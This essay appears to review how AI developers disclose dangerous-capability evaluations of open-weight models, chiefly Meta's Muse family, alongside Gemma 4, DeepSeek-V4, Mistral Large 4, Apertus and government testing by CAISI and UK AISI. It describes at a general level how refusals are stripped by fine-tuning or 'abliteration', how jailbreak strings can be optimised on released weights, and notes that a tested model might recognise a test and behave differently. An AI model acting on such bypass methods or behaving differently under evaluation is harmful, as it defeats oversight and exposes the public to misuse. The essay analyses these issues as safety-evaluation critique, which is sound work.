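Meta published far more evidence about its Muse models than about Llama 3 or Llama 4, but most of it concerns models that Meta runs on its own servers. It launched the first of them, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without releasing the weights. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company had "plans to open-source future versions", according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta then released two open-weight models, the small Muse Glimmer on 10 August and the much larger Muse Spark Open on 15 October.

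Meta judged Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk to be "high" before safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them. Several of those safeguards work only while Meta hosts the model, so the lower rating doesn't apply to a copy running on somebody else's computer. Meta would need new evidence to give an open version the same rating.

### How Meta rates a model

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, follows the company's Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and loss of human control over AI. For weapons, Meta lists three outcomes it wants to prevent:

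- People with low or moderate skill obtain weapons of low or medium impact.
- Highly skilled groups obtain high-impact weapons equivalent to known ones.
- Highly skilled groups develop biological weapons with new capabilities.

A model is "high risk" if it could substantially contribute to a scenario that leads to one of these outcomes. Meta may release such a model only after adding safeguards and checking that they reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". For Muse Spark, the key decision-makers were Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk.

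Each model can therefore have two ratings, one for what it could do without safeguards and one for the product people use. For an open-weight model, the first is usually more informative because users can remove most of the safeguards.

### What Meta published about Muse Spark

Meta gave scores on about ten public or semi-private biology and chemistry tests, usually next to rival models' scores. On SecureBio's virology test, for example, Muse Spark scored 49.7%, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and well above the expert baseline.

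Readers can check Meta's descriptions against these numbers. Meta writes that Muse Spark matched or beat its rivals on all but one of five computational biology tasks. But on a sequence-analysis task that Meta doesn't count as the exception, Muse Spark scored 60, compared with 100 for GPT-5.4, 90 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80 for the open-weight Kimi K2.5. The mistake overstates Muse Spark's capabilities, so it doesn't weaken the "high" rating.

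#### The attack-step tests

Skill in ordinary biology is only indirect evidence of danger, so Meta also built 44 tasks with the AI company Faculty and other specialists. Each task represents a bottleneck, a step where an attacker would probably fail without help. The tasks cover chemical weapons, biological weapons, and operational matters such as planning and avoiding detection.

Meta tested a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark, which hadn't gone through the usual alignment training. That version still refused many requests, so Meta also rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to rule out refusals. An autograder marked up to ten answers per task against a rubric that experts had checked. Meta called the model "possibly enabling" on a task if its answers earned an average of at least 50% of the points, and "likely enabling" if they earned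 at least 70%.

The table shows how many tasks reached at least the lower mark. Meta compared Muse Spark with three open-weight models but didn't name them. The totals for model C are smaller because it refused some tasks.

| Type of task | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Biological | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 14 |
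| Operational | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

Muse Spark passed 30 of the 44 tasks and model A passed 29. Meta couldn't rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to an attack, and treated it as high risk. Meta doesn't say how many tasks a model would have to pass to be rated high risk.

The published counts also make a trivial error easy to catch. Meta writes in the text that Muse Spark reached the mark on 53% of the biological tasks, but its chart shows 8 of 16, or 50%. With 16 tasks, the nearest possible figures to 53% are 50% and 56%. A reader given only the percentage could not have noticed the error.

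Meta discloses some larger problems. The model had no web access or other tools, so the scores are a lower bound on what it could do. But the experts had also listed "critical failures", mistakes serious enough to matter however good the rest of an answer was. Meta left these out of the scoring because the experts disagreed about how to define them, so a plan with a fatal mistake could still count as "possibly enabling".

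Another weakness is that Meta used model A as the autograder for every answer, including model A's own. If model A favoured its own answers, as some autograders do, Muse Spark's real lead over model A could be larger than one task. Meta says experts validated the rubric, but in that chapter it doesn't report how often they agreed with the autograder.

#### What Meta kept back

Meta withheld the tasks, the rubrics and the model's answers, which is easy to defend because a rubric for a bottleneck in weapons production is close to instructions for getting past it. Withholding the names of the three open models is harder to defend. Naming model A would have told attackers which free model was best at these tasks. But without the name, readers can't tell whether model A is a leading model or one that few people can run. Meta says only that model A was close to the best open-weight models of the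 time, and doesn't explain why it left the name out.

Meta says Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio supported the chemical and biological work. Other consultants reviewed some of the tasks and Muse Spark's answers, and Meta reports that their feedback was consistent with its own finding. It doesn't say how many consultants took part, how large the sample was or whether there were any disagreements.

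The evidence is most detailed for Meta's conclusion that Muse Spark was dangerous without safeguards, which few readers would accuse a company of exaggerating. The reassuring part of its conclusion depends on the safeguards, and Meta says it withheld the full list of them because disclosing it would weaken them. This reason is much stronger for a hosted model than for an open one. An attacker who learns how Meta spots suspicious accounts could avoid detection, but Meta has no accounts to watch when people run the model themselves.

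### What changed with Muse Spark 1.1

In July 2026 Meta upgraded the model and let outside developers build products on it through an API, which connects their software to the model on Meta's servers. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) repeats the chemical and biological risk ratings of "high" before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them.

| Evidence on chemical and biological risk | Muse Spark, April | Muse Spark 1.1, July |
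|---|---|---|
| General science tests | Scores, with rivals named | New scores, with rivals named |
| Attack-step tests | Results by stage, with the tasks and rubrics withheld | No new results, only a reference to April's |
| Outside specialists | Four organisations named, with their views summarised | Experience described, with no full list of names |
| Refusals | Rates for the hosted product | Rates for the hosted product |
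| Other safeguards | General types only | General types only |

Most of the science scores changed little. The largest apparent gain was on five computational biology tasks, where Muse Spark 1.1 averaged 55.2. Meta gives the older model's average as 39.2, which makes the gain 16 points. But in April it reported 46.2 for that model, which would make the gain 9 points. Kimi K2.5's average also fell between the two reports, so Meta may have rerun or rescored the tasks. Meta does not explain the lower averages in the chapter.

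The rating for cyber attacks changed more. In April, Meta rated the cyber risk "moderate" based on Muse Spark's limited abilities alone. The model solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, at the first attempt, and completed none of ten simulated attacks across several machines. By July, the new version solved 92.9% of Cybench, and Meta could no longer rule out "high" risk before safeguards. The new version still succeeded on only 5 of 869 tasks within two hours on a test of writing working exploits for known flaws.

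"Moderate or lower" therefore meant different things in the two reports. In April it described a model that wasn't good enough at hacking to cause great concern, and anyone who downloaded that model would have received the same limited hacking ability that Meta had tested, at least until they trained it further. In July it described a possibly dangerous model with safeguards around it, not all of which would have come with the download.

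Meta's evidence also has a gap on new biological weapons, the third outcome on its list. In April Meta focused on the other two outcomes because people could use Muse Spark only through Meta's own products. It said the model might pose similar risks for new weapons, and that it would assess them fully when a future deployment required it. In July it kept the "high" rating for the other two outcomes but stated no separate finding for this one. An open release makes that assessment more important because a skilled, well-funded group can retrain the weights and connect them to specialised biology software.

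### Why the lower rating doesn't travel

Meta supported the lower rating mainly with refusal rates. In April, the Meta AI assistant refused 98.0% of harmful requests in BioTIER, a benchmark of 501 prompts about dangerous biology. It also refused 86.7% of 63 virology questions that SecureBio had labeled as ones a model should refuse. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 refused 97.7% of the harmful requests in BioTIER.

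All these figures come from the complete hosted product, including protections outside the model. Meta doesn't give the model's own refusal rates in the same chapters, so readers can't tell how much of the protection comes from the weights. An open copy would start out nearly as cautious as Meta AI if the model alone refused 97% of the BioTIER prompts, but much less safe if it refused 60% and a filter caught most of the rest.

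Even a high refusal rate for the model alone would describe only the copy that people first download. Meta's other protections include deterring persistent misuse and monitoring users' behaviour over long periods, but Meta can do neither when the model runs on a private machine. Suppose someone sends 100 dangerous requests to a service that refuses 98% of them. They get two answers, and the 98 refusals may draw attention to their account. If they modify a private copy so that it no longer refuses, they can get all 100 answers without anyone noticing.

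The attacks in Meta's tests were also weaker than those available to someone with the weights. Two of its five standard attacks added a string of characters designed to defeat refusals. These strings had been optimised on other models in the hope that they would also work on Muse Spark, whereas someone with the weights can optimise a string on Muse Spark itself. Meta's attacks were also fixed in advance, though it planned to look into attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

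Before the April launch, outside testers found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in its assistant. It couldn't make such fixes in downloaded copies of an open model.

Meta said in April that it left malicious fine-tuning out of the assessment because "we assume a threat model of a user without access to model weights". That assumption was reasonable for a hosted assistant, but the April results can't show how the model would behave after the kind of fine-tuning OpenAI tested on gpt-oss before releasing it.

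In the same report, Meta promised further reports if it deployed the model in substantially different ways or released versions with different risks. It did this at least twice for hosted models. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a mode in which several AI agents work on a problem together, and includes only the tests most relevant to that change. The July report followed the move to an API. Publishing the weights is a bigger change than either of these, so by Meta's own standard it also calls for new evidence.

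### Muse Glimmer

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and derives from Muse Spark, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Meta released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In the model card, Meta rates each risk "moderate or lower", the same words it used for the hosted Muse Spark.

The rating could well be right. Muse Glimmer is about 1/27 the size of Muse Spark Open, and small models usually know less and make more mistakes in specialised work. If Muse Glimmer can't give serious help with a weapon even when it answers every question, it needs few safeguards, and the rating will still hold after people download the model.

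That argument depends on how much ability the smaller model kept. Developers often train small models on the answers of larger ones, which can make the small models more capable than their size suggests. Meta already had a suitable test, the 44 attack-step tasks. If a version of Muse Glimmer without refusals scored like model C, which reached the mark on none of the chemical tasks it attempted, the rating would be well supported. A high refusal rate would support it much less, because anyone can cheaply retrain a model of this size to stop refusing.

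### Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open is a far more capable release. It has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion of them at a time, and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports, citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, that Meta based the model on Muse Spark 1.2 and gave it extra safety training for use outside Meta's controls.

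Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) covers safety in only a few sentences. Meta says it gave the model extra training because open weights raise their own concerns. It says the results show "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It refers readers to the model card on Hugging Face for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

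It is unclear from the announcement how the model met the thresholds. Meta had rated the two earlier versions "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. The open version might have fallen below that level because Meta removed some of the model's dangerous knowledge. It might still be high risk before safeguards, with Meta counting the extra safety training as a sufficient safeguard. Or the thresholds might have changed, since Meta now refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" instead of the Advanced AI Scaling Framework it used in April and July, though this could be just a new name.

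Meta doesn't mention testing the model against hostile fine-tuning in the announcement. Short product announcements often leave out such details, so the omission isn't evidence that Meta skipped the test. But fine-tuning is a normal use of this model. In the same announcement, Meta encourages developers to customise it and recommends software for further training. Even harmless customisation can accidentally weaken refusals.

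#### Has the full report appeared?

Web and news searches on 4 December 2026, seven weeks after the release, found no full evaluation report for Muse Spark Open. Search indexes can take months to list new pages, so Meta may have published one by then.

Meta was faster to publish the safety report for the original Muse Spark. Williams (2026) wrote on 20 April in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* that the 158-page report had come out the week before, within two weeks of the launch.

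Delaying the report also does more harm with an open model, because Meta can't withdraw the weights if outsiders find a serious flaw in the report. Meta must have had enough evidence to make its own release decision by 15 October, so publishing the report on the same day as the weights would at most have delayed the launch.

### What could justify a lower rating for the open model?

The model may have become less capable in the areas that matter. Meta could show this by running the 44 attack-step tasks on a version of Muse Spark Open trained to answer everything. It would also need to try to restore the missing knowledge, as an attacker with a good collection of scientific papers might. If the model still failed most of the tasks, neither missing filters nor weak refusals would matter much.

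Another possibility is that the extra safety training is hard to undo. This would be surprising, given how easily attackers can undo such training in other open models. To show it, Meta would have to report how long it trained the model to misbehave, what data and how much computing power it used, and what the model could do afterwards. Refusal rates for the version people download wouldn't show how well the safety training survives further training.

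Meta could also argue that the release adds little because similar open models already exist. The April results partly support this, since model A did about as well as Muse Spark on the attack-step tasks. The Indian Express' *Meta's open-weight gambit points to AI's changing global play* notes that three Chinese models scored higher than Muse Spark Open on a test of coding agents. But in April the open model Kimi K2.5 trailed Muse Spark on all three of SecureBio's biology tests, by 8 points in virology.

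If model A is about as capable as Muse Spark, then by Meta's own standard it is probably high risk too. Meta's comparison could show that releasing a similar model adds little extra danger, but not that the danger is moderate. Muse Spark Open is also not the model that Meta compared with model A. It comes from a version two updates later, and coding scores are weak evidence of how much it could help somebody make a weapon.

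### Why Meta released the weights

Meta's stated reasons for open release are mostly about access. In the announcement, Meta says that people should be free to run advanced models anywhere, including at home, and that open releases help advance safety work across the field. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued against concentrating advanced AI in a few companies. According to TechCentral.ie, Wang expects open models to dominate and wants the centre of their development to stay in the United States.

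The safety argument has some merit, since outsiders can test an open model without Meta's permission. They would learn more if Meta released its own results with the model, because they could try to reproduce those results.

Wang also said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of security and performance, and Meta hasn't released the weights of Muse Wonder, its stronger model. So Meta and its critics agree that some models are too risky to release, and disagree at most about which ones. Meta doesn't explain in the announcement why it considers Muse Spark Open safe enough to release.

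In its editorial, The Indian Express raised the usual objection that nobody can recall released weights. Meta is not known to have replied publicly to criticism of the release. The promised evaluation report would be the natural place to reply, particularly if it includes results from a version of the model that Meta had tried to make dangerous.

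## What can be concluded when a report gives only a rating, or nothing?

Meta at least rated each of Muse Glimmer's risks separately. Some developers have released open-weight models with only a reassuring phrase about safety, or with no section on dangerous capabilities. Readers then have no results to evaluate, but they can still ask whether the developer ran any tests and whether anything else it published is relevant to the danger.

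Four releases differ in how much they disclose about safety. In its *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google DeepMind says it tested the safety of its open Gemma models but sums up the results in a few words. The Chinese developer DeepSeek lists no safety section in the contents of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on a much larger model. The French company Mistral published many cyber scores for Mistral Large 4. The developers of Apertus, a family of medium-sized open models, explain in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) why they left out biological weapons.

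| Model | Domains tested | Numbers given | Modified versions tested | Outside assessor named | Reason given for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | General content safety, with no separate chemical, biological or cyber results | None for safety | None reported | None | None |
| DeepSeek-V4 (preview) | No safety section listed | – | – | – | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | Cyber | Refusal rates and several skill scores | A less restricted version, for selected partners | Booz Allen, on defensive use | – |
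| Apertus 1.5 | Home-made weapons, except biological and nuclear ones | None in the results paragraph | Yes, with refusals removed | – | Attackers at home lack the equipment and materials |

A dash marks an unresolved point. The Mistral row is based on the company's announcements and press coverage, not its model card. The table leaves out Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen, Z.ai's GLM and Nvidia's Nemotron, so it provides no evidence about what those developers disclosed.

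### Gemma 4 and "minimal policy violations"

The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters. Google reports that it tested all sizes without safety filters and that "the models produced minimal policy violations". The policies cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Instructions for a weapon would presumably count as dangerous content, but Google gives no separate result for them.

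A violation rate measures how often a model gives dangerous answers, not how many it could give. Two models that each refuse 995 out of 1,000 dangerous questions will both have very low violation rates, even if one could have answered every question correctly and the other none. This difference matters a great deal once people remove the refusals, which remain in place when only the filters are turned off.

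Google is much more precise about the model's other abilities. It reports that Gemma 4 31B scored 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 42.4% for the largest Gemma 3 model. It gives the model's rating in Arena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer, as 1451 plus or minus 8. But it doesn't say how many policy violations count as "minimal", or how many prompts it used.

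Because Gemma 4 has a higher science score, readers can't rely on older tests of Gemma 3 to judge how dangerous Gemma 4 is. The score alone doesn't show that Gemma 4 is dangerous, since answering exam questions is very different from helping somebody make a weapon.

#### Did Google test for dangerous capabilities?

Google probably has more evidence about Gemma 4 than it published. It writes that Gemma 4 undergoes "the same rigorous safety evaluations" as its closed Gemini models. It published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and the framework behind that report covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation. If Google meant "the same" literally, it has results for Gemma 4 in all these areas.

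The phrase could also refer only to the content tests that Google runs on all its models. Google may have skipped the other tests because it reasoned that a small model must be less capable than a Gemini model it had already assessed. Google says it upheld the commitments in its Frontier Safety Framework, but it cites no framework report for Gemma 4.

In *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google says it aims to identify the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk "without additional mitigations". For an open release, readers would have learned more from one sentence saying that Gemma 4 was below those levels than from the violation result, even without scores. Google would also need to name the version of the framework it used, because the Gemma 4 report cites the 2024 original and Google has updated it several times since.

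### DeepSeek-V4's missing section

DeepSeek's report is mostly about engineering. The contents list has sections on the model's architecture, infrastructure, training and performance, a conclusion, and appendices with the author list and evaluation details. DeepSeek mentions several technical limitations in the conclusion but doesn't discuss dangerous capabilities there either.

V4's performance results are a reason to want safety tests. DeepSeek says that the larger version, at maximum effort, did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks. It estimates that the model trails the leading closed models by about three to six months. Anyone can download this model, which by DeepSeek's account reasons better than Gemini 3 Pro, a model for which Google published a dedicated risk report.

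V4 could still be worse than Gemini 3 Pro at biology, because reasoning benchmarks don't test laboratory work. DeepSeek reports that V4 trails Google's later Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of knowledge. Readers can conclude that V4 is capable enough to need testing, but not that it would fail the tests.

DeepSeek also calls this version a preview, so more documents may follow. In 2025, it published a paper in *Nature* on an earlier model, R1, months after releasing the weights. A journal version can include material missing at release, which is a good reason to search again before saying a developer has published nothing.

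### Mistral's cyber scores

Mistral launched a public preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. It released them on 29 October (Euronews, *Mistral releases latest AI model for download*, 2026). Mistral promotes the model's cyber skills as a reason to use it, so it publishes many scores that readers worried about those skills would also want.

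According to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, the preview solved 93% of the hacking puzzles in Cybench. That is about the same as Muse Spark 1.1, for which Meta could no longer rule out "high" cyber risk. The similar scores suggest that Meta might have treated Mistral's model as potentially high risk too, although Meta also considered other tests and the two companies may have run the puzzles differently.

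Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier and says it adapted its safeguards accordingly, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports. In the release announcement, Mistral says that the model, with its refusals intact, refused an average of 96.6% of malicious cyber requests across three public benchmarks.

#### What Mistral's chart adds about its rivals

Mistral ran the same refusal test on other open models:

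| Model | Harmful cyber requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51% |

These results partly fill the gaps in the Gemma and DeepSeek reports. The 84% for Gemma 4 and Google's claim of "minimal policy violations" could both be right, although they seem to conflict. Google probably used different prompts, and a model can answer a question without giving any real help. Mistral had an obvious interest in choosing a test on which it came first, but the benchmarks are public, so anyone who doubts the ranking can run them.

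#### Who tested the unrestricted version?

Mistral said before the release that cybersecurity experts and government authorities would test a version with fewer restrictions, according to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions*. Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami* adds that the testing partners had the same model with limited moderation and extended cyber capabilities. That version is closer than the ordinary preview to what an attacker could get from the weights. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that Mistral would publish the weights after completing the security tests.

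All three articles describe plans. They don't name the authorities, and they appeared too early to report any results. Mistral's release announcement does quote the consulting firm Booz Allen, which tested the model's ability to find flaws in source code and was satisfied with it. That outside assessment addresses how useful the model is to defenders, but not whether it is safe to release.

Mistral also kept training the model for three weeks after the preview. The model's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line, rose from 28% to 41%, while its score on the Cyber Index, a combined measure from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, rose only from 50 to 51. Anyone who tested an early version would therefore have got a roughly accurate estimate of the final model's skill at finding and fixing software flaws, but would have underestimated how well it could carry out longer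 tasks on a computer.

### Apertus 1.5 and a reason readers can dispute

The developers of Apertus consider a moderately skilled attacker who asks the model how to make a weapon at home. They exclude biological weapons because making and maintaining them takes specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons because the parts are hard to obtain, assemble and deliver. They add that tests for these weapons matter for frontier models but are not a primary concern for a medium-sized one.

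The developers then tested "abliterated" versions of the model, edited to remove refusals. These produced realistic-looking recipes. The developers judged that none contained enough information to make a weapon at home or went beyond what is available on the web. They concluded that the models were "safe to release".

This conclusion is hard to check because the results paragraph omits the number of recipes and who judged them. The developers attribute the recipes' flaws to "concept collapse", which seems to mean that the model's grasp of the subject broke down. If the editing caused that breakdown, as may have happened with OpenAI's o1, someone who removed the refusals more carefully might get better recipes.

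The reason for leaving out biology is easier to evaluate because it depends on a stated assumption. A reader could object that an attacker might have access to a university laboratory, or that the model could help someone choose and buy the equipment. The developers could reply that a medium-sized model adds little even then. DeepSeek's readers can't have this argument because they don't know whether DeepSeek considered biological weapons at all.

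### What does silence support?

If a report has no section on dangerous capabilities, the developer may have run no tests, kept the results private, shared them only with an authority, or described its testing elsewhere, as Z.ai did for GLM-5.3. A missing section on its own therefore isn't evidence of withholding.

Readers can infer that a silent developer has something to hide only if they already know that it has results. In that case, silence is suspicious because a developer with good results would want to publish them. An invented example shows how much difference this knowledge makes. The second column gives a reader's initial beliefs, and the third gives the reader's estimates of how often each kind of developer would say nothing.

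| Possibility | Belief before reading | Chance of silence | Belief after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 50% | 100% | 63% |
| Test with reassuring results | 40% | 50% | 25% |
| Test with worrying results | 10% | 90% | 11% |

Each figure in the last column is the second column multiplied by the third, divided by the total chance of silence (79%). For worrying results, that is 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.79, or about 11%. Silence should make the reader more confident that no test was run, but hardly more concerned that worrying results were withheld.

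If the reader learns that the developer did run tests, the first row no longer applies, and the chance of worrying results starts at 20%. Finding nothing published would raise that chance to 31%. This model fits Gemma 4 better, if Google did put it through the same evaluations as Gemini.

If a developer never publishes dangerous capability results, good or bad, readers can't infer anything about the results from their absence. A developer that usually publishes them and suddenly stops deserves more suspicion.

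#### No test is also a problem

The small change in the last row shouldn't reassure readers, because if the most likely explanation is that nobody tested the model, then nobody, including the developer, knows how dangerous it is. This may not matter much for a weak model. But for a model that its developer places a few months behind the frontier, releasing the weights without testing would be a more serious failing than testing it and publishing too little.

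If a developer has no test results, it would be wrong to accuse it of withholding evidence. It would have to run the tests before it could release a summary or show the results to a reviewer, whereas a developer with unpublished results could do either without further testing.

#### Results that went only to an authority

Mistral's plan to involve government authorities makes this explanation plausible for Mistral Large 4. According to news.at, Mistral also says that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, tests open and closed models to understand their cyber abilities, but that doesn't establish that ENISA tested Mistral Large 4.

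Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models have had legal duties under EU law. The law has exemptions for freely licensed models, but not for those with systemic risk, which it presumes when a model's training used a very large amount of compute. news.at found nothing in Mistral's documents about how Mistral Large 4 is classified, so readers can't work out which of these duties apply to it.

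An authority can also test a model without the developer's involvement, as governments have done with some Chinese models. These tests may produce evidence that the developer has never seen.

### What does a bare rating add?

A bare rating is slightly better than silence, because it implies that the company considered the question and it puts the company on record. If outsiders later found that Gemma 4 readily gave dangerous instructions, they could hold Google to its word "minimal". But that word has no agreed meaning, so Google could reply that the number of violations was still minimal. Meta's "moderate or lower" for Muse Glimmer is somewhat firmer, because Meta has published a framework that describes its risk levels.

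A developer can disclose much more than a rating without revealing anything hazardous. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives an invented example in which a model stays below a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer keeps the prompts private but states that there were 2,400, that it had relaxed the model's refusals and that it had turned off all other safeguards. It also admits that it did not estimate the error rate of the language model used as a judge, or control for the possibility that the tested model recognised the test and behaved differently.

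With 2,400 independent prompts, the sampling error on any percentage would be at most about two points. Readers would know that sample size wasn't the main weakness and could focus on the judge. They can't tell from the phrase "minimal policy violations" which part of the evaluation to question.

### Does publishing more attract more criticism?

Critics can only find mistakes in what a developer publishes, so they can't find any in a report that has no safety section. OpenAI published two accounts of the gpt-oss cyber ranges, so readers can see that they conflict. Readers can also see that Meta got a percentage wrong for Muse Spark, because Meta published the counts as well.

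In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning assessment of gpt-oss as "based on a moving target, tied to internal frameworks and made without external oversight". They also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks "without presenting comparable evaluations". This second criticism is fair, but it takes only one sentence because DeepSeek and Alibaba gave them no methods to discuss.

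Their charge against OpenAI is also a little too strong. Nobody outside the company could block the release, but METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang reviewed the tests. OpenAI disclosed enough for critics to find fault, and it didn't get full credit for the review.

If this happens often, a company could reasonably conclude that its next report should be shorter. It would save the cost of the tests, avoid embarrassing headlines and give rivals less to quote. The effect is probably weaker in cybersecurity, where customers want a capable model, than in chemical weapons, where no company would advertise how well its model plans an attack. Mistral, for example, advertises that its model can reproduce real software flaws, while leading closed models score near zero because they refuse.

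#### Is partial evidence better than none?

Outsiders can test some incomplete evidence, such as Mistral's refusal rates and most of its cyber scores, and rivals can't easily dismiss a result they can reproduce. A phrase like "minimal policy violations" gives outsiders much less to test, because they wouldn't know whether the violation rate they measured contradicted it.

Partial evidence can also mislead readers if the developer chooses which part to publish. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of looking safe on any one test, and the developer runs ten independent tests. The chance that the model looks safe on at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the developer published only that result, readers would be worse informed than if it had published nothing. Stating the number of tests would prevent most of the harm, because readers would know that nine results were missing.

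Mistral's preview is a mild example of selection in the other direction. The company promoted its 82% score on a test of reproducing and fixing software flaws, the highest of any model evaluated. The test was one of three in the Cyber Index, and Tom's Hardware reports that the model scored 51% and 16% on the other two. Someone who saw only the 82% would think the model more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, than someone who saw all three scores.

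On balance, partial evidence is better than silence if the developer says what it left out, but worse if the developer presents a favourable selection as the whole. Critics can make disclosure more attractive by counting missing information against developers as well as mistakes, as Stanford CRFM does in its transparency reports. By that standard, OpenAI's flawed account of gpt-oss would score well above the DeepSeek-V4 report, judging by the latter's contents page.

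## What do governments see that the public does not?

A developer that won't publish its evidence can still show it to a government, whose experts may have security clearance and know about threats that nobody discusses in public. The main government bodies that test models for dangerous capabilities are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

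No known public record shows that either institute tested Llama 3, gpt-oss or Muse Spark Open before Meta or OpenAI released the weights. Both have tested other open-weight models, mostly Chinese ones and usually after release, and have published more numbers than many developers do. But in those tests they produced new evidence and didn't examine the evidence that developers had withheld.

### An agreement is not a test

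In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Such agreements also allow experts from other agencies to take part and some of the work to happen in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

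NIST didn't list the 40. American officials also didn't say which models they had tested or what had changed in the renegotiated agreements, according to Mediafax's *SUA vor testa modelele AI înainte de lansare*. An agreement therefore shows that a government had a way to test a company's models, but not that it tested a particular one. The lack of a public record is only weak evidence that no test took place.

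Meta had no testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, when it released the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in July 2024. The institute announced its first agreements a month later, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta doesn't appear to have named any government tester for Llama 3.

OpenAI had agreements with both institutes when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In an update on that work, OpenAI writes that UK AISI began testing its safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which are both hosted products. In the gpt-oss announcement, OpenAI says only that "external experts" reviewed its method, and the three reviewers it names elsewhere (METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang) are all private. Nothing OpenAI has published supports the idea that either institute tested gpt-oss, though someone who knew that OpenAI worked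 with them could easily assume it.

In June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer that hadn't voluntarily submitted its models for government review, according to a New York Times report summarised in Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*. A Meta spokesperson said the company hoped to sign an agreement soon. It may have done so before releasing Muse Spark Open in October, but there is no public record of a signing, and Meta mentions no government tester in its announcement of the model.

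Press coverage can hide this kind of gap. In May, the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that every major American frontier lab now took part in pre-release testing. Meta did not take part, so the claim was true only if Meta was not counted as a major frontier lab.

### Testing a model that anyone can download

CAISI doesn't need a developer's permission to test an open-weight model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used the settings Z.ai recommends and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure it had set the model up correctly. A university with enough computing power could do the same.

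The university would have more trouble with the comparison, because CAISI measured GLM-5.2's cyber skills against closed American models with their filters off, and the public can't get these versions. So the most important thing CAISI had beyond the public weights was access to other companies' models.

The two institutes have published at least four assessments of open-weight models from Chinese developers since late 2025:

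| Model | Published | Timing | Main finding on ability | Test of biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | A month after release | Below leading American models, especially at cyber and software tasks | None reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Shortly after release | About 8 months behind the frontier overall | None reported |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Three weeks after release | Similar to a model released 4 months earlier at cyber tasks, and 6 months earlier overall | How often and in how much detail it answers |
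| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Four days before the weights were due | Well below the best models at cyber tasks, but above GLM-5.2 | None reported |

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the set in advance and included two benchmarks that DeepSeek couldn't have trained on. CAISI (2026) found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 performed about as well as models that were only two months old.

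This is a good example of an outside test correcting a developer's numbers. The correction is smaller than the comparison of scores suggests, because DeepSeek was more modest in its text, where it estimated a gap of three to six months. The correction also concerns general ability, and none of the nine benchmarks would show whether V4 could help somebody make a weapon.

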